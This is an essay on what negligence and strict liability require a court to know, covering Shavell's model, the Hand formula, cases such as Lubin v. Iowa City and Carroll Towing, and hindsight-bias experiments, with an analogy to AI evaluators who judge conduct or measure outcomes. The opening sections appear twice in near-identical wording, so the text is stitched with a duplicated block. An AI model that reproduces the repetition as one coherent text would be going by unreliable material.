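# What negligence and strict liability each require an adjudicator to know

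## The two liability rules and what each is said to require

Accident law has two basic rules for deciding who bears the cost when one person's activity harms another. Under negligence, an injurer pays for the harm he causes only if he took less care than the court thinks he should have. Under strict liability, he pays however careful he was. Economists have compared the two rules since the 1970s, mostly to find out which one leads people to behave better. They also pointed out that the rules require courts to know very different things. On their account, a judge applying negligence has to know what the injurer did and what he should have done, while a judge applying strict liability only has to know how much damage there was. Anyone who evaluates an AI system has a similar choice between judging what the system did and measuring what happened as a result.

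### A burst water main

A burst water main is a good first example because the person whose basement floods could hardly have prevented it. In *Lubin v. Iowa City* (1964), decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa, a city main broke and flooded a store's basement, damaging the merchandise. The owners sued on grounds that included liability without fault (another name for strict liability), negligence, and *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the fact that such an accident happened.

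The trial court kept the strict liability claim from the jury, and the jury found for the city. According to Quimbee's *Lubin v. Iowa City*, a summary of the case, the trial court thought this result unjust, ordered a new trial and invited the state's highest court to consider strict liability. That court held the city strictly liable because, according to Lexplug's *Walker Shoe Store, Inc. v. Howard's Hobby Shop*, a summary of a later Iowa case, the main lay underground, where it could not be inspected or maintained, and was going to fail eventually. The two rules therefore led to opposite results for the same flood and ruined stock.

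In England, section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 makes a water company liable for damage from an escape of water from its pipes, "however caused", with a few exceptions, such as an escape that was wholly the victim's own fault. Keating Chambers' *Jonathan Mortimore v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2018) describes a claim under that section over a flood in October 2014. The company accepted liability, so the court did not have to decide whether it should have replaced the pipe earlier. The parties still needed a trial to settle the size of the loss.

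The *level of care* is how much money or effort an injurer puts into making harm less likely or less severe. *Due care* is the level a court demands under negligence, and *damages* are the sum a liable injurer must pay. Negligence is by far the more common rule. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, says strict liability is reserved mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

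### Why both rules lead to the same care

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, has set out the standard model several times. The version in Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Call his spending on care *x*. The probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as he spends more, and an accident causes harm *h*. Expected harm is the probability times the size, *p(x)h*. The social aim is to make the total of care and expected harm as small as possible, that is, to minimise

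*x + p(x)h*

The level of care that does this is optimal care, written *x\**.

The model also assumes that the injurer is rational and risk-neutral, so he treats a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 the same as a certain loss of $10,000. It further assumes that he has enough money to pay for any harm he causes, and that the court can determine without error how careful he was.

Shavell's example has three levels of care and an accident that costs 100. The last two columns show what the injurer can expect to pay under each rule if the court sets due care at the moderate level.

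| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost | Injurer's cost under strict liability | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth doing. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2. Moderate care is therefore optimal, even though high care would prevent two more accidents in every hundred. This result follows from counting the cost of care as well as the harm from accidents, though people new to this way of thinking sometimes find it callous.

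With no liability, the injurer takes no care, since care costs him money and the harm falls on someone else. Strict liability fixes this by making him pay for the harm as well. His total costs become 15, 13 and 14, the same as society's, so he chooses the level of care with a total cost of 13.

Under negligence he also chooses moderate care, but for a different reason. If he takes no care, he is liable and can expect to lose 15. If he takes moderate care, he spends 3 and owes nothing when an accident happens. High care would cost him 6 and gain him nothing, because moderate care already protects him from liability.

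The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the court sets due care at *x\**. The injurer won't spend more than *x\**, because spending *x\** already frees him from liability. If he spends less, he is liable, and his expected cost is *x + p(x)h*. By the definition of *x\**, that is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which is more than *x\** as long as some risk of harm remains. So he does better to spend *x\**.

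Under either rule, then, one careful injurer in ten still has an accident. Under strict liability he pays the 100, and under negligence the victim bears the loss. Shavell (2005) points out in *Liability for Accidents* that no court in the model ever finds an injurer liable for negligence, because every injurer takes due care to avoid it. The court's ability to tell moderate care from none affects injurers only through the threat of liability. Real courts often find people negligent, partly because both people and courts make mistakes.

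### What each court has to know

Both rules produce the same behaviour in the model, so Shavell turns to their other differences, starting with the information a court needs. Under strict liability, he writes in the 2002 text, "a court need only determine the magnitude of the loss that occurred". Under negligence, the court must also establish the level of care the injurer actually took and calculate the optimal level. For a road accident, this means finding out how fast the driver was going and how fast it would have been appropriate to go. To calculate the optimal level of care, the court needs to know what different levels cost and how much each reduces the risk.

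The table gives a rough idea of the gap. A court applying strict liability needs one number from the example, the harm of 100. A court applying negligence needs the 100, the row the injurer was on, the three costs of care and the three accident probabilities. That is eight facts against one, and the probabilities are the sort of thing that nobody may ever have measured. (Courts rarely try to fill in a whole table. The best-known shortcut, the Hand formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented.)

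A court cannot include in the standard of due care something it cannot find out. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. A court is unlikely to learn this about a particular driver, so under negligence he has no legal reason to check as often as he should. Under strict liability he has a reason, because he pays for the accidents he causes by not looking.

I would not read the claim as saying that strict liability makes the hard calculation unnecessary.

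## The two liability rules and what each is said to require

Accident law has two basic rules for deciding who bears the cost when one person's activity harms another. Under negligence, an injurer pays for the harm he causes only if he took less care than the court thinks he should have, while under strict liability he pays however careful he was. Economists have compared the two rules since the 1970s, mostly to find out which one leads people to behave better. They also pointed out that courts need to know very different things to apply them. A judge applying negligence has to know what the injurer did and what he should have done, whereas a judge applying strict liability, on this account, only has to know how much damage there was. Anyone who evaluates an AI system has a similar choice between judging what the system did and measuring the results.

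### A burst water main

In *Lubin v. Iowa City* (Supreme Court of Iowa, 1964), a city water main broke and flooded a store's basement, damaging the merchandise there. The store's owners, who could hardly have prevented the flood, sued on several grounds, including liability without fault (another name for strict liability), negligence, and *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from the fact that such an accident happened at all.

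The trial court kept the strict liability claim from the jury, and the jury found for the city. According to Quimbee's *Lubin v. Iowa City*, a summary of the case, the trial court thought this result unjust, ordered a new trial and invited the state's highest court to take up strict liability. That court held the city strictly liable. Lexplug's *Walker Shoe Store, Inc. v. Howard's Hobby Shop*, a summary of a later Iowa case, explains that it did so because the main was underground, could not be inspected or maintained, and would eventually fail. The same flood and damaged stock therefore led to opposite results under the two rules.

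In England, section 209 of the Water Industry Act 1991 makes a water company liable for damage from an escape of water from its pipes, "however caused", with a few exceptions, such as an escape that was wholly the victim's own fault. Keating Chambers' *Jonathan Mortimore v United Utilities Water Ltd* (2018) describes a claim under that section over a flood in October 2014. The company accepted liability, so the court did not have to decide whether it should have replaced the pipe earlier, but the two sides still needed a trial to settle the size of the loss.

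The *level of care* is the money or effort an injurer spends to make harm less likely or less severe. *Due care* is the level a court requires under negligence, and *damages* are the sum a liable injurer must pay. Negligence is the dominant rule. According to *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008), courts keep strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives.

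### Why both rules lead to the same care

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, has set out the standard model several times. Shavell (2002), in *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*, starts with accidents that only the injurer can prevent. Call his spending on care *x*. The probability of an accident is *p(x)*, which falls as he spends more, and an accident causes harm *h*. Expected harm is the probability times the size, *p(x)h*. The social aim is to make the total of care and expected harm as small as possible, that is, to minimise

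*x + p(x)h*

The level of care that does this is optimal care, written *x\**.

The model assumes that the injurer is rational and risk-neutral, so he treats a 10% chance of having to pay $100,000 the same as a certain bill of $10,000. It also assumes that he has enough money to pay for any harm he causes, and that the court can judge without error how careful he was.

Shavell's example has three levels of care and an accident that costs 100. The last two columns show what the injurer can expect to pay under each rule if the court sets due care at the moderate level.

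| Care | Cost of care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total social cost | Injurer's cost under strict liability | Injurer's cost under negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 15% | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Moderate | 3 | 10% | 10 | 13 | 13 | 3 |
| High | 6 | 8% | 8 | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Going from no care to moderate care costs 3 and reduces expected harm by 5, so it is worth doing. Going from moderate to high care costs another 3 but reduces expected harm by only 2. Moderate care is therefore optimal, even though high care would prevent two more accidents in every hundred. This result follows from counting care as a cost, though it can look callous.

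Without liability, the injurer takes no care, because care costs him money and the harm falls on someone else. Strict liability changes this by making him pay for all the harm he causes. His costs then equal society's, at 15, 13 and 14 for the three levels of care, so he chooses the level that costs 13.

Under negligence he also chooses moderate care, but for a different reason. If he takes no care, he is liable and can expect to lose 15. If he takes moderate care, he spends 3 and owes nothing when an accident happens. High care costs him 6 and gains him nothing, because moderate care is already enough to escape liability.

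The argument doesn't depend on these particular numbers. Suppose the court sets due care at *x\**. The injurer won't spend more than *x\**, because spending *x\** already frees him from liability. If he spends less, he is liable, and his expected cost is *x + p(x)h*. By the definition of *x\**, this is at least *x\* + p(x\*)h*, which is more than *x\** as long as some risk of harm remains. So he does better to spend *x\**.

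Under either rule, then, an injurer who takes moderate care still has a 10% chance of an accident. If one happens, he pays the 100 under strict liability, while the victim bears the loss under negligence. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, points out that in the model, no court applying negligence ever finds anyone liable, because every injurer takes due care. The court's ability to tell moderate care from none therefore affects behavior only as a threat. Real courts do find people negligent, partly because people and courts make mistakes.

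### What each court has to know

If both rules produce the same behaviour, the choice between them has to rest on something else, and Shavell compares the information each requires. Under strict liability, he writes in the 2002 text, "a court need only determine the magnitude of the loss that occurred". Under negligence, the court must also establish the level of care the injurer actually took and calculate the optimal level. In a road accident, this means finding out how fast the driver was going and what speed would have been appropriately safe. To work out the safe speed, the court needs to know what different levels of care cost and how much each reduces the risk.

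The table gives a rough idea of the gap. A court applying strict liability needs one number from the example, the harm of 100. A court applying negligence needs the 100, the row the injurer was on, the three costs of care and the three accident probabilities. That is eight facts against one, and the probabilities may be things that nobody has ever measured. (There are shortcuts. The best known, the Hand formula, compares the cost of an omitted precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented.)

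The standard of due care can include only behavior that a court can find out about. Shavell's example is how often a driver checks his rear-view mirror. A court is unlikely to learn this about a particular driver, so under negligence he has no legal reason to check as often as he should. Under strict liability he has a reason, because he pays for the accidents that result from not looking.

Under strict liability, someone still has to compare 15, 13 and 14, but that person is the injurer. How well this works depends on whether he knows his own pipes better than any judge could.

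The one-item list is also slightly incomplete, because an injurer pays only for harm that he *causes*. The court must therefore establish that he caused the harm as well as measure it. *Economic Analysis of Alternative Standards of Liability in Accident Law*, a Harvard teaching essay, describes the court's task under strict liability as deciding whether the defendant caused the injuries, and does not mention measuring them. Shavell adds in a footnote that the disadvantage of negligence may shrink or even reverse when victims can also take care.

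The history of the idea gives another reason for caution. Guido Calabresi (in 1970) and Richard Posner (in 1972) started the economic analysis of accidents with mainly informal arguments, and in 1973 John Brown first proved that both rules lead to optimal care. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) then added the activity level, which is how much of a risky activity people do, as distinct from how carefully they do it. Under negligence, a driver who takes due care owes nothing however many miles he drives, so he drives too much. But the article also assumes, for ease of exposition, that courts have no trouble telling whether someone took due care. The proofs are about incentives and take the court's knowledge as given. The claim about information is a comment on those proofs that lists what a court would need to know but not how hard each fact is to establish, and one fact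 could be harder to establish than eight.

### From courts to AI evaluators

The comparison carries over to AI with a few substitutions. An AI evaluator, meaning a person or model that scores, approves or rejects what an AI system does, takes the place of the court. The AI system takes the place of the injurer. The standard for approval stands in for due care, and the penalty for damages. (When someone sues over harm from an AI product, the adjudicator is an ordinary court and the injurer is usually a company. That is a separate case.)

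The analogy between liability law and AI evaluation is inexact in places. An injurer pays damages and plans around them. An AI system in training gets a lower score, which changes how it behaves later, and with a system already in use the evaluator may simply block the output. Still, the evaluator faces the same problem as a court. Suppose an AI agent is asked to clear old records out of a company's database. The evaluator can ask whether the agent did this properly, for instance by making a backup first. This is a *conduct judgement*, and it requires some idea of what the agent should have done. Or the evaluator can count the records deleted by mistake, which is *consequence measurement* and requires no opinion about backups.

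The choice between negligence and strict liability is separate from the choice of when the law steps in. Shavell's (2003) *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* sorts legal methods by whether the law steps in before an act, after the act regardless of whether harm occurs, or after harm. A city that fines a hotel for having no sprinklers, whether or not there has been a fire, is penalising an act. Tort law applies only after harm, under negligence as well as strict liability. A negligence court judges conduct, but only after harm has occurred, such as a flooded basement. An evaluator who reads the agent's commands and approves them before they run also judges conduct, but does so before the commands can cause harm.

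| | Before the result is known | After the result is known |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging conduct** | An evaluator approves or rejects an action; a city fines a hotel for missing sprinklers | A court applies negligence |
| **Measuring consequences** | Nothing to measure yet, only a forecast | A court applies strict liability; an evaluator counts the lost records |

The forecast in the lower left of the table belongs in the conduct row, since expected harm helps determine what someone should have done. *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", illustrates this with a method for training AI. The agent learns from its immediate reward plus an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improved the prospects for what comes later. The overseer judges the action by the consequences he expects it to have.

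Shavell's claim about information compares the two cells on the right, where both courts already know what happened. An evaluator working in advance is worse off than the negligence court in one way, because the evaluator has to consider all the ways things could go wrong. After a flood, the court knows which pipe burst and can concentrate on the precautions that would have saved it.

The evaluator is better off in another way, because knowing the result can mislead. The Harvard essay gives the example of a 1% chance that a spark from a chimney sets fire to a neighbour's house and does $10,000 of damage. The expected harm is $100. Once the house has burned, a court that looks only at the actual loss will think the owner negligent for leaving out a precaution that would have cost $9,999. A negligence court has to disregard the fire and judge the owner by the original 1% risk, whereas an evaluator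 who approves actions in advance doesn't yet know the result.

An evaluator who approves every action in advance also has more cases to judge than a court does. If a hundred injurers each take moderate care, about ten of them will have accidents, and a court will see at most those ten, while the evaluator has to judge all hundred.

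## How a court judges whether care was adequate

A negligence court usually starts from an *untaken precaution*, a specific step that the plaintiff says the defendant should have taken and did not. It rarely tries to work out the best possible level of care. The court has to find out what the defendant did, what the precaution would have cost, and how much risk it would have removed, as things looked before the accident. If the precaution was worth its cost, leaving it out was negligent. The court must also decide whether the precaution would have prevented this particular harm.

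### The Hand formula

The best-known statement of the comparison comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1947. The barge *Anna C* broke loose in New York Harbor, hit another vessel and sank with a government cargo aboard. Two other companies had failed to tie it up securely. The court still had to decide whether the barge's owner, the Conners Marine Company, was also to blame because the bargee (the man who looked after the barge) was absent.

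Keeping a bargee aboard was therefore the untaken precaution. The court easily found out what had happened instead. Grady (2019), in *The American Negligence Rule*, recounts that the bargee left at five in the afternoon on 3 January and the barges broke away at about two the next afternoon. The bargee had made up a story to explain his absence, and Judge Learned Hand treated it as evidence that he had no excuse.

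Hand went through twelve earlier cases of absent bargees and found no general rule in them, so he proposed one. Call the probability that the barge breaks away *P*, the size of the resulting injury *L*, and the burden of adequate precautions *B*. The owner is liable if

*B < PL*

Hand never put numbers into this. He reasoned that the harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, crews were constantly moving barges in and out, and someone might well do the work badly in the rush. But a bargee has to go ashore sometimes. Hand concluded that the company should have had a man aboard during daylight working hours, and left open whether it needed one at night. It is also odd, as Perry (2023) points out in *Harmful Precautions*, that Hand weighed the burden on the bargee of staying aboard, although he was supposed to be judging the company.

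As Hand wrote it, the formula fits a precaution that removes the whole risk. Most precautions only reduce it, so the court should compare the extra cost with the *reduction* in expected harm. If the defendant spent *x₁* on care and the plaintiff says he should have spent *x₂*, leaving out the difference was negligent when

*x₂ − x₁ < [p(x₁) − p(x₂)]h*

with *p* and *h* as in Shavell's model.

### A railway that sets fire to crops

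*The Hand Approach to the Negligence Standard of Care* (Pandya, 2025) uses the example of a coal-powered railway that crosses farmland. Its trains have a 50% chance of starting a fire each year, and a fire destroys $200,000 of crops on average. The railway could fit spark arresters, which catch burning particles before they leave the engine, or electrify the line.

| Precaution | Yearly cost | Chance of fire | Expected harm | Reduction in expected harm |
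|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $100,000 | $0 |
| Spark arresters | $35,000 | 30% | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Electrification | $200,000 | 0% | $0 | $100,000 |

The railway is negligent if it doesn't fit spark arresters, because they cost $35,000 and save $40,000. It is not negligent for failing to electrify, even though only electrification would stop all the fires. A farmer whose lawyer proposes only electrification should therefore lose, even if the railway took no precautions.

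The cost of a precaution includes whatever the defendant gives up by taking it. In another version of the example, electrification costs only $35,000 and prevents as many fires as spark arresters do. But the railway makes a profit of $350,000 a year from passengers, many of them enthusiasts who come for the steam engines, and it would lose 60% of that profit by electrifying. The full cost is therefore $35,000 plus $210,000, or $245,000, to save $40,000. A court that counted only the $35,000 would wrongly conclude that the railway should have electrified.

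Sometimes a precaution that would protect the plaintiff would endanger other people. In *Cooley v. Public Service Co.* (1940), a storm brought a power line down on a telephone wire, and the loud noise traumatised a woman who was on the phone. She argued that the power company should have insulated its lines or hung a wire-mesh basket beneath them. As Grady explains, the New Hampshire Supreme Court rejected both ideas because a broken line would then have been more likely to stay live and electrocute someone in the street.

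Perry argues that courts almost always overlook costs of this kind. He imagines a driver taking a busload of medical staff to a hospital. Slowing from 50 to 30 miles an hour would cost the driver $50 and reduce the expected harm to pedestrians by $500, so under the usual test he is negligent if he doesn't slow down. But the delay would also deprive patients of about $480 worth of care, bringing the total cost of slowing down to about $530, more than the $500 it would save. To recognize this, the court would have to know who was on the bus and how much their time was worth to the patients, who are not parties to the case.

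The reduction in risk is usually harder to establish than the cost, because the court needs two probabilities, one with the precaution and one without. Hand warned in a later case that the quantities in his formula are hard to estimate precisely. Errors matter most when the precaution's cost is close to its expected benefit. Spark arresters are worth buying only if they lower the yearly chance of a fire by more than 17.5 percentage points ($35,000 divided by $200,000). They lower it by 20, so overestimating the reduction by three points would change the verdict. Electrification costs more than the $200,000 of damage it would prevent even if a fire were certain every year, so a court could reject it without knowing how often trains start fires.

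*Adams v. Bullock* (1919) was an easy case of this sort, which the court decided without needing to estimate the probability of an accident. A twelve-year-old boy crossing a bridge in Dunkirk, New York, swung an eight-foot wire, which touched a trolley company's electric wire below and burned him. The jury found for the boy, but New York's highest court overturned the verdict. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that no such accident had happened before and that one was just as likely anywhere else along the route, so the company would have had to guard its wires everywhere. It could not insulate them, because trolleys draw their power from bare wire.

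The last step is causation. *General Negligence and Causation* (2025), a set of model instructions for judges in Massachusetts, has jurors ask whether the same harm would have happened without the defendant's negligence. The plaintiff has to show that it more likely than not would not have. In the railway example, spark arresters would prevent 20 of every 50 fires. A farmer with only these averages can show a 40% chance that arresters would have saved his crops, which is not enough. He needs evidence about his own fire, such as where it started and what kind of spark started it. If he has none, the railway may owe him nothing even if it was negligent.

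### Whether the court has to find the optimum

Shavell lists the optimal level of care among the things a negligence court must know. Grady's account of what courts do suggests that they can often decide cases without knowing it. In *Crafter v. Metropolitan Railway* (1866), a man slipped on the stairs at King's Cross station in London. His lawyer proposed three precautions the railway had not taken: replacing the worn brass edging on the steps, adding handrails, and using lead edging, which would have stayed rough. The jury awarded him £105, but the appeal court overturned the award because it thought the evidence too weak. Neither the jury nor the appeal court had to work out the best staircase design for 43,000 passengers a month. In *Cooley*, the court accepted that some worthwhile precaution might have existed, but the plaintiff had to identify and prove it.

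A court that compares what the defendant did with one proposed precaution needs five facts, however many levels of care are possible: the harm, what the defendant did, the extra cost of the precaution, and the chance of an accident with and without it. A court that wants to find the optimal level of care needs eight facts if there are three possible levels, and 22 if there are ten. The single comparison still requires two probabilities, which are among the hardest facts to establish.

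The plaintiff's lawyer now searches for a precaution the injurer should have taken, and has good reason to search well because one successful proposal wins the case. But the precaution that wins may not be the best one. In Shavell's example, the total cost of care and expected harm is 15 with no care, 13 with moderate care and 14 with high care. High care costs 6 more than no care and reduces expected harm by 7. If the injurer took no care, the plaintiff can therefore win by proposing high care, although moderate care is optimal.

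The verdict against that injurer is correct, because he should have done more. But if other people conclude from it that the law requires high care, they will spend 6 where 3 would have been better. The plaintiff also has a reason to propose high care. Of every fifteen accidents that happen with no care, moderate care would have prevented five and high care seven, so it is easier to argue that high care would have prevented his own accident. The defendant can make the good reply that moving from moderate to high care costs 3 and saves only 2, but the court must then consider all three levels of care again.

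The same ambiguity arises when both sides were careless and the court divides the loss according to how careless each was. An injurer who took no care fell 3 short of due care, but 6 short of the precaution the plaintiff named.

Economists usually recommend that the court start from what the defendant did and ask whether one more precaution would have been worth its cost. Birger (2015), in *Negligence as Optimization Puzzles*, a Yale dissertation, calls this the marginal approach. It works well if each additional bit of care prevents less harm than the last, costs at least as much, and does not affect how well other precautions work. Under those conditions, there is always another worthwhile precaution until the defendant reaches the optimal level of care. Birger argues that the conditions often fail.

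In another of Pandya's railway examples, two precautions are worth buying together but not separately. Spark arresters cost $50,000 and alone reduce expected harm by $40,000. A water tank that crews can use to put out fires costs $15,000 and alone reduces expected harm by $12,500. Together they cost $65,000 and reduce expected harm from $100,000 to $10,500, a saving of $89,500.

Suppose one railway has bought neither device and another has bought only the tank. If the court considers one precaution at a time, the first railway isn't negligent. The second is, because adding spark arresters would cost it $50,000 and reduce expected harm by $77,000, from $87,500 to $10,500. The second railway loses its case because it spent money on safety, so a railway that understood the rule would never buy the tank.

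Past mistakes cause a different problem. Suppose the railway in the original example has already paid for a poor device that lowers expected harm to $75,000. Adding spark arresters would lower it only to $55,000, because the two devices catch many of the same sparks. The arresters would now cost $35,000 and save $20,000, so the railway is right not to buy them. But it may have been wrong to choose the first device, since arresters alone would have saved $40,000. If courts consider only whether the next precaution is worth its cost, a company can protect itself by buying a mediocre device first. If they instead compare the company's precautions with the best plan it could have made from scratch, they may push it into spending that no longer makes sense.

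Birger concludes that neither method is right in general and that finding the best combination of precautions is unworkable. He wants courts to decide case by case how far back to look and how many alternatives to consider. This seems to lose much of the benefit of making a single comparison, since a court would have to understand how the precautions interact before it could choose a method. A less demanding solution is to let the plaintiff propose several precautions as a package, as Pandya does. Ten possible precautions can make 1,023 packages, but the plaintiff only has to find one that passes, and the court still makes only one comparison.

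So a court can decide whether one defendant took too little care without knowing everything on Shavell's list. It needs something closer to the full list if everyone else is also to learn from its verdict how much care to take.

### What courts use instead of numbers

Courts usually don't use figures to make even the single comparison. They rely on other people's judgements about what is worth doing, most obviously custom. If nearly everyone in a trade takes a precaution, it is probably worth taking, and if nobody does, it probably isn't. In *Crafter*, one judge remarked that brass edging was common on the stairs of public offices and river steamboats. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand was prepared to let custom decide whether a bargee had to sleep aboard.

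A custom can also be bad. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs lost the barges they were towing in a storm after missing weather warnings that a working radio would have picked up. Tugs did not yet generally carry such radios. Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole trade may be too slow to adopt new devices that are already available. Custom mostly reflects what is worthwhile for the people in the trade, who do not bear all of the harm. But a court willing to reject a custom needs another way to know what the trade should have done.

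Statutes and regulations can supply a standard of care. A legislature that sets a speed limit has already weighed, at least roughly, the drawbacks of driving slowly against the accidents it prevents, so the court only has to find out how fast the driver was going. In many American states, breaking such a safety law counts as negligence in itself, while in others it is evidence of negligence. However, a fixed limit doesn't account for differences in risk between, for example, noon and four in the morning.

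In medical cases, courts depend heavily on experts. Grady quotes a California instruction under which a doctor is negligent only if he was less skilful, knowledgeable or careful than other reasonable doctors would have been. Jurors can't know what to expect of a reasonable doctor unless someone tells them, and courts sometimes dismiss a case because the plaintiff has no expert. The expert often testifies about what competent doctors normally do, which is again evidence of custom.

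For some accidents, the plaintiff doesn't have to name a precaution. Under the Massachusetts version of *res ipsa loquitur*, jurors may infer negligence if accidents of this kind don't typically happen without it, if the evidence rules out other causes, and if the matter was the defendant's responsibility. The usual example is a surgical sponge left inside a patient. The jury doesn't need to know what the surgeon did wrong, but it does need some idea of how often such accidents happen to careful people. The answer is fairly obvious for sponges but much less so for an old water main like the one in *Lubin v. Iowa City*, where the jury did not find the city negligent.

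Juries also get very little help with the comparison. Kelley and Wendt (2002), in *What Judges Tell Juries about Negligence*, found that 48 of the 50 American states had standard instructions for judges to read out. New York's describes negligence as a failure to use the care that a reasonably prudent person would have used, and contains no formula. The Massachusetts version comes closer to one, suggesting that jurors consider how likely an injury was, how serious it might have been, how obvious the risk was, and how burdensome it would have been to avoid. These are the factors in Hand's formula, but the judge doesn't tell jurors to multiply or compare them. Grady notes that many courts do give instructions of that kind in cases about defective product designs.

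Scholars disagree about what the reasonable person represents. Kelley and Wendt set out five readings. The juror might be asking whether an ordinary person would have foreseen the danger, whether the precaution was worth the burden, whether the conduct was wrong by the community's moral standards, whether the defendant behaved as a careful and considerate person would have, or whether the defendant broke a local safety convention. These readings require very different knowledge. A juror who applies the last one has to know the local convention but doesn't need to estimate probabilities. Nobody finds out which reading the jurors used, because they report only whether the defendant was negligent. Another jury may reach the opposite verdict on nearly identical conduct.

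On Grady's reading of the cases, cost-benefit analysis still matters, but mainly as a limit that judges impose on juries. Judges overturn verdicts that hold a defendant liable for omitting a precaution that wasn't worth taking, as they did in *Adams* and *Cooley*, but they rarely overturn a verdict for a defendant who omitted one that plainly was. In a 1902 Georgia case, a surgeon left a sponge in a patient, the jury found for him, and the appeal court upheld the verdict. When patients sue the federal government over the same mistake, a judge decides without a jury and almost automatically finds that the care was inadequate.

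Shavell answers the complaint that real courts don't do the arithmetic by claiming only that they behave roughly *as if* they were minimising total costs. On his account, courts use ordinary ideas about fairness and demand more care when harm is more likely, more serious or easier to prevent. This is plausible for the direction of the adjustments but gives weaker support for their size, and Shavell himself says that nobody knows whether the match is more than qualitative.

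### What the inquiry leaves out

A plaintiff can only propose a precaution that he can prove the defendant didn't take. Courts therefore tend to leave a driver's habit of checking his mirror out of the standard of care, because it is hard to prove that he didn't check.

Courts usually don't consider how much of an activity someone does, either. Shavell gives an example in which someone gets a total benefit of 40 from doing something once, 60 from doing it twice and 69 from doing it three times. Each time costs him 3 in care and causes 10 of expected harm to others, even when he is careful. The third time adds 9 to his benefit but costs 13 in care and expected harm, so he should stop at two. Under negligence, he takes due care and owes nothing for accidents, so he compares the 9 only with his own cost of 3 and does it a third time.

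A court could fix this by treating the third time as negligent, but it would have to know what the activity was worth to him. Shavell's example is walking a dog. A court can say with some confidence that a dog that snaps at people should be on a lead. It can't easily say how many walks are too many, because it doesn't know how much the owner enjoys them. It would also have to find out how often he had walked the dog before the day it bit someone. A court may still find an outing itself negligent if it is very dangerous and has little point. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of driving down a narrow, icy mountain road, which may be negligent however carefully the driver goes.

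Courts find it even harder to assess research that nobody did. In *Blyth v. Birmingham Waterworks* (1856), part of a fire-hydrant system failed in an exceptionally cold winter and flooded a house. The jury found for the homeowner, but the appeal court overturned the verdict. It treated the company's ignorance as a complete defence because the system was new and the company had no experience of what such a frost would do to it.

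The homeowner might have argued that the company should have studied the effects of frost before it installed the hydrants. To win, he would have had to prove what a study that never took place would have cost, and that it would have discovered the problem in time. *The T.J. Hooper* wouldn't have helped him much, because the radios in that case already existed and tug owners could buy them. Under strict liability, the company would have had to pay for the flood anyway, so it would have had a reason to do the research whenever it expected the results to be worth the money. The court would not have had to decide whether the research was worthwhile.

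### Estimating a risk after the accident

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once it has happened. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) tested how it affects negligence judgements by giving 76 Stanford undergraduates a fictional case about a drawbridge in Duluth.

In one experiment, students considered a city that could pay someone to operate a bridge in winter, when no boats use the river. If ice and debris pile up against the bridge, the operator can raise it and prevent a flood. He costs $100,000 a year, and a flood would do $1,000,000 of damage, so hiring him is worthwhile if the yearly chance of a flood is above 10%. One group heard this as a planning meeting and decided whether to hire the operator. A second group heard it as a trial in which the city had not hired anyone, a flood had damaged a bakery in the first winter, and the bakery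 was suing. Both groups heard actors give nearly identical evidence for about half an hour, including sixty years of river levels.

In the planning meeting, 6 of 25 students (24%) wanted to hire the operator. At the trial, 15 of 26 (58%) found the city liable for not hiring him. A third group heard the trial with additional instructions to think about how events could have turned out differently. In that group, 14 of 25 (56%) found the city liable, so the instructions made no noticeable difference.

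The researchers made the task about as easy as a negligence case can be. They named the precaution, gave its cost and the size of the harm, and worked out the 10% threshold, so the students had to estimate only the probability of a flood. Knowing that the flood had happened was enough to raise many of their estimates above the threshold. But the study was small, the students decided alone instead of deliberating as a jury, and nobody told them that the plaintiff has the burden of proof. A trial may also make people more inclined to blame someone than a planning meeting does.

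Later experiments with other designs found a similar effect. In *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, Kneer and Skoczeń report ten experiments with 2,043 participants in total. In the first, people read about a strawberry farmer who houses her workers near a river. One year she skips the flood protection and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one version nothing happens, and in the other a flood kills a worker and his two children. Compared with people who read the first version, those who read about the flood thought it had been more likely and judged the farmer more negligent.

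To check whether these people simply believe that outcomes should count, the researchers showed both versions side by side to another group. About four in five people then gave the two farmers the same rating for negligence and almost the same probability of a flood. It seems most people agree that the outcome shouldn't affect these judgements when they can see that it is the only difference, but a court only ever sees the version with the flood.

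Legal training doesn't seem to prevent hindsight bias. Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* summarises a 2016 study in which Aileen Oeberst and Ingke Goeckenjan found the bias in judges' assessments of negligence too. Attempts to repeat Baruch Fischhoff's 1975 experiments, which started this research, have had more mixed results. FORRT's replication database entry, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists three. One succeeded, with 890 participants and a medium-sized effect, and two more recent ones failed. None of the three was about negligence, so they don't directly undermine the mock trials, but they are a reason not to treat the size of the effect as settled.

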